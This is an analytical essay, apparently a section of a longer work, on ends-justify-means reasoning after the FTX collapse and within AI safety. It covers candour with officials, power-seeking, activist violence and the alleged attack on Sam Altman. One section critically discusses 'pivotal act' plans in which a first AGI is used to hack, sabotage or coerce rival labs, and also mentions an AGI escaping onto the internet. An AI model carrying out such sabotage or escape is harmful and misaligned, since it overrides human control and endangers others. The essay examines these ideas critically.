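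Her explanation doesn't depend on a special theory of morality, because any organisation with weak controls can be fooled. But she allows that moral blindness may have played a part, and suggests that people who considered themselves "experts in good intention" may have thought standard controls were for others. She also thinks people want to be certain they are good, and that mixing only with those who agree with them is an easy way to feel certain.

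Cremer and Luke Kemp had earlier written *Democratising Risk*, a paper questioning the methods of existential risk research. Some effective altruists urged them not to publish it, fearing that the field would lose vital donations. After it appeared, a dozen wrote to Cremer privately to thank her or to admit that they had been afraid to speak publicly. She chose which messages to quote, so they don't show how common this fear was, but they are direct evidence of self-censorship, which surveys and public posts would probably miss.

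Most of these people say they kept quiet because they feared for their careers, which differs from the silence Janis described. The requests not to publish are closer to his idea, because the people making them wanted to protect the group's work from criticism for the sake of its mission.

In January 2023 about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, anonymously published a critique of more than 20,000 words, most of it written before FTX collapsed. They argued that the movement tried to make each member more rational but neglected what makes a group reason well, such as variety and independence. They also thought the movement welcomed "shallow" criticism, meaning small technical corrections in its own language, but resisted "deep" criticism of its leaders, funding and basic assumptions.

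Their best example was an essay entered in a 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism. Its writer, who used the pseudonym Sven Rone for fear of harming their career, discussed the conflicts of interest that came with relying on Bankman-Fried. Carmichael quotes the essay's warning, from that September, that an ethical or legal scandal around him would inevitably damage the movement. The essay did not win a prize. Another member of the movement gave reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried in a comment, but deleted it after readers voted it down heavily.

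The judges had asked for criticism, and the essay named the movement's largest new donor and described the risk correctly. They may have received many warnings and been unable to tell which one would come true. But because somebody had raised the question before the collapse, the lack of response is more revealing than if nobody had.

The anonymous writers didn't reject the idea that theory had made the conduct seem permissible. They described a willingness to consider extreme actions to protect vast amounts of future value as one of the movement's orthodox views. They also warned that people who reason with rough, subjective numbers can justify almost anything. So a person can think both that weak institutions failed to stop the harm and that the ideas made it more likely.

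Some members replied that better governance of the charities would have made no difference. One thought that the Future Fund had been governed well enough, and that any undue power Bankman-Fried had over it was irrelevant to the missing billions. The Future Fund had let many outsiders make grants, which was close to one of Cremer's proposals. Cremer herself pointed out that Enron reported its conflicts of interest thoroughly and evaded the rules anyway. In the forum discussion, she agreed that the collapse hadn't proved her proposals right, but said they were standard measures that would reduce many kinds of risk.

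She is probably right. Her measures couldn't have protected FTX's deposits, but they might have changed how leaders handled the 2018 complaints and whether those leaders vouched for Bankman-Fried afterwards.

In *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"* (2022), a commenter was less hopeful, citing the cynical rule that whoever has the gold makes the rules. A movement with only two or three very large donors can't easily set conditions for them. Dependence on money is therefore an alternative explanation to moral blindness. Researchers could test the two explanations by looking at small donors. If grantmakers also failed to question a modest gift from a member with a bad reputation, they probably trusted him because he was one of their own.

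One member objected to Cremer by appealing to the stakes, comparing her demands to know who controlled the movement's funding to stopping Frodo, the hero of *The Lord of the Rings*, to question his decision procedures while his enemy prepares to kill everyone. The member didn't object to criticism in general, and conceded that communists had also claimed urgent reasons to seek influence. Still, the comparison presents scrutiny as an obstacle to the mission, and by that reasoning there would never be a good time to scrutinize a group that is saving the world.

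Good governance matters most if nobody can reliably identify dangerous people. *My updates after FTX* assumes that more than 1% of people in the movement were reckless, deceptive or otherwise able to do great harm. At 1%, a random group of 20 donors and founders has an 18% chance of including at least one such person, and a group of 100 has a 63% chance. When others argued about whether Bankman-Fried's relationship with Ellison should have raised suspicion, Yudkowsky thought auditors should check the books of any two firms that could profit by colluding as though their chief executives were dating.

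### Whether members learned the wrong lessons

Three days after the bankruptcy, an anonymous member using the name "burner" posted *Wrong lessons from the FTX catastrophe* (2022). People were already urging effective altruists to "go back to bed nets", meaning proven work on global health. In reply, burner argued that Bankman-Fried's conduct had no bearing on whether longtermism was true, that the problem was financial crime, and that the movement should keep its ambition. The post also defended earning to give as still sound, since most people who do it commit no fraud.

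On this account, moral confidence neither permitted the fraud nor hid it. The logic is hard to fault, because a bad man can hold a true belief. But even if the future does matter enormously, someone who knows this may be more tempted to cheat than someone who doesn't, and burner's argument doesn't address that possibility. In the post, burner accepts that there may be lessons about overconfidence, concentrated power and trusting leaders, so burner and Cremer disagree less than the title suggests.

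In the comments on *Wrong lessons from the FTX catastrophe*, one reader objected to dismissing hostile critics. The reader argued that if critics had long predicted this kind of crisis and the movement had not, members should trust those critics more, even the ones who argued in bad faith. The reader admitted that some people make their vague old predictions sound more specific after the event, but thought a few predictions had been fairly specific.

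A calculation with invented figures shows how much one case should count as evidence. Suppose 2% of cryptocurrency founders commit a major fraud, and ten founders are committed utilitarians. If their philosophy makes no difference, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the ten is a fraudster. If it triples the risk, the chance is 46%. Someone who previously saw a 10% chance that utilitarianism triples the risk should now put it at about 22%, a substantial increase that still leaves it much more likely that utilitarianism makes no difference.

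Other commenters disagreed about whether anyone could have foreseen the collapse. Geoffrey Miller, who followed the industry, remembered FTX as a respected company with fewer warning signs than several others. He thought that sometimes a bad actor simply fools people. Another commenter, Sabs, replied that the collapse of an unregulated offshore exchange with a hedge fund on the side was the opposite of surprising. Elsewhere on the forum, a member recalled a crypto trader saying that August that Bankman-Fried "comes across a bit evil". The trader used FTX anyway and lost most of his savings, so even someone who distrusted Bankman-Fried might not have guessed that the deposits were gone.

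Sabs also suggested that the forum had just been reminded not to think the best of everybody. The moderators issued a warning about rudeness and asked for more generosity towards others. They were enforcing a sensible rule for discussion. But assuming good faith is a bad way to vet a donor, and people who practise it every day might find it hard to stop.

The reader who defended the critics also observed that many effective altruists seemed to feel they had failed more by never asking the important questions than by answering them wrongly. This observation best fits Janis's symptom, but it is a stranger's impression of other people's feelings, formed within a week or so of the collapse. Minutes showing whether anyone at the Centre or Effective Ventures asked those questions would be far better evidence.

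*Who's at fault for FTX's wrongdoing* mocked the rush to accept blame. It imagined that Ellison had used customers' deposits to buy huge numbers of books by her favourite novelist, who would presumably have to share the guilt. The writer made the point with an old joke about a man who humbles himself too much: "He has no right to make himself that small; he is not that great." The joke is a good warning against vanity in self-criticism, but the comparison with a novelist is weak, because no novelist had advised Bankman-Fried on his career or vouched for him to an investor.

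A later forum post argued that reacting as strongly as possible to the latest scandal would only produce the next one. After FTX, people said that members should have denounced a star chief executive on the strength of a few warnings. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, many people blamed the directors for acting too hastily. The writer thought the movement had made mistakes both times. The post is a fair caution about how much evidence to demand before accusing someone, but it gives no reason to skip an audit.

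### Whether self-criticism answers the charge

The movement publishes a lot of criticism of itself, so it seems to question its own morality at least sometimes. Members ran a prize contest for critics, and Cremer and Kemp's paper attracted 253 comments. Cremer was unimpressed because the movement's leaders had praised the criticism but changed nothing important.

Much of the criticism does not question whether the group is good. Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) called for guardrails to keep the movement's tenets from becoming "justifications for malfeasance", but added that this was no time to give up on a movement that had saved lives. Vox disclosed that its section on these topics had accepted a grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation. *On Leif Wenar's Absurdly Unconvincing Critique of Effective Altruism*, a reply to an essay by Wenar, is more explicit.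 Its writer could accept every claim in the essay and find nothing that threatened "my core belief in the goodness of the effective altruism movement".

That sentence sounds like Janis's symptom, but it may be a considered judgement. A person can question whether a movement that pays for malaria nets is good, conclude that it does more good than harm, and reasonably say that a few bad charities don't change the total. It would be worrying if a member couldn't say what evidence would change their mind.

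Some members did question whether the movement, and they themselves, were good. The member who compared the prices of a year of healthy life also argued that FTX would probably not have existed without effective altruist institutions. On that view, the movement might share responsibility for about $8 billion of damage. The same member saw a more than 10% chance that efforts to expand the movement had done net harm. Another doubted that everyone condemning Bankman-Fried would have resisted the same temptation, and was unsure about themselves too.

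But nearly all of this criticism came after the collapse, when being harsh was safer and more fashionable. The criticism published in 2023 is good evidence that members could examine their movement's morals, but not that its leaders had done so in 2018 or 2022. The discouraging response to Rone's essay and Cremer's proposals is better evidence about that period.

### What changed after the collapse

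The first changes were in personnel. The Future Fund's staff and advisers, including MacAskill, resigned the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. By April 2024 MacAskill had no formal responsibilities at any organisation that runs the community and gave only limited informal advice. He remains a prominent spokesman for the movement's ideas, and Mounk has since interviewed him about Bankman-Fried's motives.

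Effective Ventures strengthened its finance and legal teams and adopted stricter checks on donors. In December 2023 it announced that its projects would become independent organisations and that it would then close. A board with one project should find oversight easier than the single board that oversaw about a dozen. But trustees who move in the same small circle may trust the same people, even if they sit on separate boards.

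After FTX collapsed, longtermist organisations had fewer large donors and at first relied even more on Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, partly to signal that it wanted to work with more donors. Having more donors would make it easier for organisations to refuse any one of them, provided the donors don't all take the same advice.

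Attitudes to governance seem to have shifted as well. Fodor (2022) argued in *The FTX crisis highlights a deeper cultural problem within EA* that members didn't value good governance enough. His post scored 452, compared with 284 for burner's and 713 for Hubinger's condemnation of fraud. The forum gives some voters more weight than others, and people upvote posts they merely find useful, so these scores are only a rough sign of what members thought.

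Cremer's more ambitious proposals fared worse. She had offered to advise on trials of shared decision-making over grants, and said after the collapse that MacAskill's team had never got back to her. One member thought several of her ideas, such as whistleblower protection, were obviously worth adopting, and was surprised by how little public discussion they received. Another had been suspicious of FTX before it fell, and had set up a prediction market and investigated a little, but couldn't see what else to do. A confidential place to report concerns about donors might have helped, especially if it had also held the 2018 complaints.

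Kagan's call for an external inquiry with public results also went unanswered. In one later discussion, a member asked others not to claim that the problems were fixed unless they could say exactly what had caused them and what had changed. The member wrote that too many people had carried on with "roughly business as usual".

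## Disputed means in AI safety: candour, power and violence

People who work on AI risk have also argued about means unrelated to FTX. Some hide their real views from officials, and a few have defended plans to sabotage other people's computers. In April 2026, prosecutors charged a man with trying to kill Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; the man had written about AI's danger to humanity.

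### Candour with officials

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, accused much of the AI safety community of lying. When they discussed a pause in AI development with researchers, investors and politicians, they kept hearing that it would be best to stop all progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can, but that this wasn't feasible. Anyone who demanded it would supposedly look extreme, and politicians would then take their modest proposals less seriously. According to this reasoning, people should promote the modest proposals and keep quiet about their belief that stopping would be best, while avoiding outright lies.

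Leahy and Alfour replied that hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leads people to believe something false. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, under which an AI company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. They said many safety researchers praised these policies loudly while privately thinking that a saner world would already have stopped. As a result, people kept telling Leahy and Alfour that most of the community disagreed with them. The pair also accused Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop the policies, of "the loudest silence".

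Christiano's 2016 rule, to act as if everyone will know, would count against such silence. An official who knew that the adviser wanted all AGI work to stop would hear his praise for a scaling policy differently. But Leahy and Alfour quote no private statements by Christiano or anyone else they accuse, so readers can't check whether he was hiding anything.

The people Leahy and Alfour criticised appealed to the stakes, at least indirectly, by saying they were playing an "inside game" and had to be tactical to gain influence. Leahy and Alfour call this "lying for personal gain", which is a bit unfair to someone who wants influence to prevent human extinction. It is still ends-justify-means reasoning if the tactics mislead people, and Greaves and MacAskill's exemption for serious side constraints does little to prevent this kind of minor dishonesty.

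Leahy and Alfour argue that people should be honest even if honesty seems to increase the chance of doom. They think hiding one's beliefs is morally wrong, but they argue mostly from consequences, saying that lies mislead potential allies and make lying more acceptable, and that junior staff copy their leaders. A reader who thinks only consequences matter could accept these claims and still decide that his own silence is an exception.

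The most popular reply, from a commenter called Daniel, objected to the word "lie". He thought hiding a belief could be misleading, but said most people wouldn't call it lying. He also denied that campaigning for a second-best policy is dishonest. For example, someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour might campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. Daniel considered this perfectly honest unless the person misrepresents their preference elsewhere.

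Daniel's defence works for a campaigner who would admit to preferring $20 if asked, but not for one who lets people think $15 is all he wants, which is closer to what Leahy and Alfour allege. Transcripts of what advisers told officials would largely settle which description fits, but neither side produced any.

Another reader complained that Daniel's comment had by far the most votes but barely addressed the main issue. This reader thought the community often criticised the style of unpopular arguments to avoid engaging with them. That would be a mild form of the pressure on doubters that Janis described, but readers may simply have disliked being called liars. Daniel replied that he had nothing useful to add on the main issue, and that loaded definitions make it harder to find the truth.

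A follow-up post, *On lies and liars*, reports an odder defence, in which someone argued that omissions aren't lies because witnesses in court swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as the truth. The example supports Leahy and Alfour at least as well, because courts ask for the whole truth so that witnesses won't mislead a jury by leaving things out.

Some people who disliked the accusation agreed that withholding beliefs does damage. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a published conversation, a participant called Olivia says that people who don't state their full beliefs make it harder for everyone else to be honest. She had once held views very like Leahy and Alfour's, but had become more sympathetic to people working with government since moving to Washington. She may have learned how policy gets made or adopted the habits of the people around her, and she would probably find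 it hard to tell which.

The consequences she describes can keep a majority silent. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 of 100 experts want AGI work to stop. Ten will say so regardless, and the other 50 will say so only after at least 20 people have. The 50 never speak, because only ten people have, and a minister who consults all 100 concludes that only ten want the work to stop. Each of the silent 50 is right that few experts publicly support stopping, but that is because the 50 stay silent. Janis's illusion of unanimity might spread this way from a group to the officials it advises.

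### One decisive act

Some people in these circles have considered a "pivotal act", a plan that wouldn't require persuading officials. Whoever first builds a safe AGI would use it for one intervention large enough to stop anyone else from building an unsafe one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems. He has called this unrealistic, and uses it to show how drastic a real pivotal act would have to be.

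Andrew Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, set out the argument he kept hearing for such plans. Critch, an AI researcher who also worries about extinction, put it roughly like this:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first team builds a safe AGI but lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one eventually.
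3. The first team should therefore use its AGI to destroy the hardware of the others.

Critch more or less accepted the first two steps but denied that the third followed from them. The methods he had in mind included hacking competitors and deleting their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their machines, and threatening them until they shut down.

Critch had heard the argument from dozens of people. Some were joking or exaggerating, but at least a dozen meant it, and said that forcing other labs to close was the only morally right thing to do. These people knew that sabotage is normally wrong and justified it by what it would prevent, which is plain ends-justify-means reasoning. But they were discussing a technology that didn't exist, and Critch didn't think most of the community agreed with them. He also said that the successful labs, such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, didn't seem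 to hold this view.

His main objection was that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A lab that intends to attack its rivals has to hire people comfortable with that. Outsiders will not want to work with them, and colleagues may start to distrust one another. Staff also change jobs, so rivals will hear about the plan and fear for their own safety. They will then race to build AGI first and take more risks, which makes extinction more likely. The plan damages what it was meant to protect, as fraud does when it discredits its own cause, so higher stakes don't help to justify it.

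Critch also thought that supporters of pivotal acts had overlooked an easier option. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it builds AGI. It could demonstrate these to neutral, influential outsiders, who could then help to regulate the technology.

One reader answered that supporters hadn't overlooked this but were much more pessimistic about persuading anybody, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. In *Pivotal act intentions*, the discussion on another forum, a critic said Critch had listed the difficulties of acting alone without showing that they were greater than those of getting all the major governments to act together. In reply to a defender named John, Critch said John was judging the act without counting the harm of intending it.

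Both replies depend on estimates that nobody can check. Suppose a pivotal act has a 10% chance of preventing extinction and governments have a 5% chance. Acting alone looks better, unless the race it sets off lowers the chance of survival by more than five percentage points. Someone who has already decided that governments are hopeless will find the plan attractive and Critch's objection minor.

Critch accepted some uses of force. He thought humanity should develop ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, but that AI labs shouldn't be the ones to plan this. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, his June 2022 sequel, he suggested that many states and companies could each build part of an "AI immune system". Devices around the world would use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI.

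In a scathing reply, Yudkowsky asked how the "world global dictatorship" operating these devices would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such plans are frightening, and that a vague proposal only sounds gentler.

This exchange doesn't look much like Janis's symptom. Ethical fading works partly through euphemism, whereas Yudkowsky insisted on the ugliest description of his own side's ideas. But describing coercion frankly doesn't limit its use. A developer who decides that his AI is safe enough to disarm everyone else would be relying on the feeling of being an exception, which Yudkowsky told people in 2008 to distrust.

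The idea of a pivotal act came back after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, which disappointed many people and revived older theories about how AGI might arrive. *We should think about the pivotal act again* objects that people could build new chips after somebody burned the old ones, and that the plan pays too little attention to people and power structures. If so, one act of sabotage would not be enough, and the group behind it would have to keep controlling other people indefinitely, which is much harder to justify than destroying their chips once.

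### Seeking influence

Few people in AI safety advocate sabotage, but many raise money and look for influential jobs. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo (2024) argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. His examples included seeking influence in governments and companies, giving jobs and grants to people who share the community's worries, keeping research secret, and recruiting students.

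Ngo was careful not to call anyone selfish. He accepted that nobody achieves much without some power, but thought the AI safety community sought it more than most other advocacy groups. He thought this was because its members are more consequentialist, feel more urgency and responsibility, and focus on elites who think alike. Many also believe that the rest of the world won't act until it is too late. On this account, people who think humanity's survival depends on them have a strong reason to want more control.

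Ngo warned that outsiders can't easily tell seeking power for good reasons from ordinary ambition, since both lead to the same behaviour, so they judge a group by how much power it would gain, whatever its reasons. He thought this was sensible, because people often invent good reasons for seeking power after the fact. He recommended informing the public, creating mechanisms that stop power from becoming concentrated, and caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already worry about AI. He also told readers to give up the idea that it was their job to "ensure" that things go well, because that idea makes them want to control everybody who might get in the way.

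Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote this. Some readers found it strange that he criticised a small community for seeking power while his employer was trying to build the most powerful technology in history, and noted that OpenAI might benefit if the community lost influence. He had acknowledged in only one paragraph that AI companies seek power too, saying that people already took this for granted. His job there is a reason to examine his argument closely, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

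A later reviewer thought the advice had turned out to be almost irrelevant, because American politics polarises any issue that voters care about and AI safety would have become divisive however modestly its advocates behaved. That may well be true of the backlash, but the reviewer considered only whether seeking power works. People who try to control decisions that affect everyone also owe the others some say in them. Blunt made a similar point about donors.

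### What insiders call mistakes

In *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean (2024) asked 17 AI safety experts whether their community had made any big mistakes. He interviewed them for FAR.AI, a research organisation, between March 2023 and February 2024. Nine complained about too much abstract theory, eight thought the field was too insular, and six criticised how it communicated with the public. Most of these are complaints about strategy, which a person can make without doubting the group's goodness.

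A few answers came closer to ethics. Ngo raised the concerns about power that he later set out in his post. Holly Elmore condemned people who hoped to solve the problem through "elite shady back-room deals", for example by reaching powerful positions in AI companies and influencing the values of the first AGI. In 2017, though, she had asked Constantin to consider that pushy recruiting might be worthwhile. Elmore also thought people had developed longtermism "basically so that AI safety could be the most important cause". McLean's summary gives no evidence for this claim.

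Five of the experts thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed. Concern about safety helped inspire the founding of all three, and they now compete to build the technology their founders feared. Daniel Filan compared this to people who are very worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. Starting an AI company isn't normally wrong in the way fraud is, but the founders exposed everyone else to a risk that they themselves thought could be enormous. Jamie Bernardi was more positive about OpenAI, because ChatGPT had made the public and politicians pay attention.

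Three respondents thought the community was too close to these companies. Many safety researchers work for them and so have a reason to want their employer to win. Some contracts also limit what staff may say about the company, in a few cases for life. A researcher who has signed one may be silent because of the contract rather than out of strategy or cowardice.

Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, said the community had "quite possibly" been harmful for the world, which is hard to reconcile with an unquestioned belief in the group's morality. But he also thought a lot of its arguments were too abstract, and a well-meaning group can do harm through bad reasoning without behaving unethically.

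McLean's account of the mistakes doesn't mention FTX, although it had collapsed only four months before his first interview. The experts may have considered the fraud effective altruism's problem rather than their own. McLean asked mainly about strategy, so the omission is only weak evidence that they were ignoring the fraud. He warns that his sample wasn't representative. He chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, was available. His counts are minimums because respondents didn't all discuss the same things.

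### Governments' force and private violence

Yudkowsky has been as candid about state force as he was about burning GPUs. In a March 2023 TIME article, he called on governments to ban large AI training runs everywhere and to enforce the ban, if necessary, by destroying a data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of war. Leahy and Alfour praised him as one of the few people who clearly and publicly called for a stop.

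The proposal isn't peaceful, since an air strike could kill people, but it doesn't call on readers to attack anybody. Governments would negotiate the rule openly, and the owners of a data centre would know about it in advance and could avoid the strike by complying. A private attacker makes up the rule himself and enforces it on people who had no chance to dispute it. The defence is weaker when the data centre is in a country that refused to sign the treaty. A government that accepted any risk of war to prevent extinction would be in much the same position as Häggström's president.

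Some activists have gone on hunger strike. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes how Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters in September 2025 and refused food for 30 days, taking only vitamins and electrolytes. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Reichstadter wrote that those "who have everything at stake" could not stand by. Hunger strikers risk their own health and harm nobody else, so in the terms of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale their protest is personal sacrifice rather than instrumental harm.

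Reichstadter had helped found the group Stop AI with Sam Kirchner. They met through PauseAI, which campaigns to pause the development of advanced AI. Both wanted to use civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI does not allow.

Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes Kirchner as a 27-year-old electrical engineer who became increasingly extreme. The last time a friend saw him, he reportedly said it was too late for non-violence. In November 2025 Stop AI said publicly that he had assaulted another member, who had refused him access to the group's funds. He disappeared that month. His friends warned the police that OpenAI's staff might be in danger, and the company's headquarters went into lockdown. When Omni published its summary, he was still missing.

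The most serious case involves Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that he travelled to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company and threw a Molotov cocktail at the man's home early on 10 April. It alleges that he then went to the company's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair, and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reports that local prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and that no one was injured.

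Police allegedly found him with kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning", which called for the killing of AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), he also wrote about "our impending extinction". If the allegations are true, he gave the stakes as his reason. The document doesn't seem to have relied on longtermism, since someone who expects everyone to die soon doesn't need to count future generations to justify drastic action. It ended with a message to the executive that if he survived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself, an appeal utilitarians don't usually make.

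His lawyer, however, said that he was in a mental health crisis and that prosecutors had overcharged what was at most a property crime (Duffy, 2026, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*). His parents said that he had recently developed mental health problems and had never harmed anyone. The trial may clarify how far fear of AI motivated him, but illness and belief can both contribute to an act.

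A person in his position might appeal to self-defence instead of consequences. Almost everyone thinks force is permissible against someone about to kill innocent people, so a rule against doing harm may not restrain someone who sees an AI executive that way. But self-defence requires an imminent threat and force that would stop it. Killing a chief executive meets neither condition, because the danger is uncertain and the company would appoint a successor and continue its work. It would also discredit everyone else who worries about AI.

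Other incidents that reporters group with this one have less to do with extinction. Three days earlier, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor and left a note opposing data centres. In another case that Ellis and colleagues describe, a man threatened the children of Anthropic's employees because of an alleged theft. Another man got into Anthropic's lobby on 15 April and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed" and that he had to warn someone. He may have been giving a warning, not making a threat. Together, these cases show that AI companies face more danger, but not that people who fear human extinction have become violent.

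### How the organisations responded

Moreno-Gama had posted in PauseAI's online chat, which anyone can join. PauseAI said he was not a formal member and that the attack was the opposite of everything it stood for. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum earlier that year whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting after being told it would. It also said it had removed its co-founders after they made provocative statements about violence in 2025.

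Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist whom Duffy interviewed, thinks that violent radicals can make the moderate parts of a movement seem more credible. If he is right, a peaceful group might benefit from violence that it sincerely opposes. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, feared that such attacks would instead make an overwhelmingly peaceful movement look bad. Because condemning an attack afterwards is easy, rules adopted in advance are better evidence that a group opposes violence. Morgan described PauseAI's ban on direct action in February, about seven weeks before the attack, whereas Stop AI itself is the source for what it told Moreno-Gama.

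OpenAI condemned the violence too, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, added that some criticism of AI was not necessarily responsible and that ideas have consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping all AI critics together as "doomers", though he softened his complaint after reading Lehane's full remarks. Both men had a point. Someone who tells the public that a company will kill everyone should expect a few unstable people to hear it, and should say clearly that violence is wrong and useless. But if the danger is real, the risk of an unstable listener doesn't justify hiding it, which Leahy and Alfour would call lying.

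### The trouble with collecting bad cases

News reports of attacks and arrests don't show whether fear of AI makes people more violent. Searching for attacks by people with that fear will turn some up, just as studying only fiascos turns up groupthink. To tell whether the fear increases violence, a researcher would also need to know how many people have it, and how often similar people without it commit similar acts.

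Public cases probably make violence in AI safety look more common than it is, and may make quiet dishonesty look less common. A firebombing gets into the newspapers within hours, but an adviser who misleads a minister may leave no record.

Good conduct is also easy to miss, because an adviser who tells an official something unwelcome, or a researcher who turns down a powerful job because he distrusts his own motives, rarely makes the news. But some examples are public. Critch argued against pivotal acts among people who supported them, Wolfe criticised a senior colleague under his own name, and Christiano's research centre returned its FTX money.

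Kirchner's friends took the harder step of warning the police about a founder of their own group. Effective altruism's leaders reportedly did much less about the 2018 complaints against Bankman-Fried. But the danger from Kirchner was easier to recognise, because his group said he had already assaulted a colleague and given up on non-violence. His friends also didn't risk losing a large donor by reporting him.
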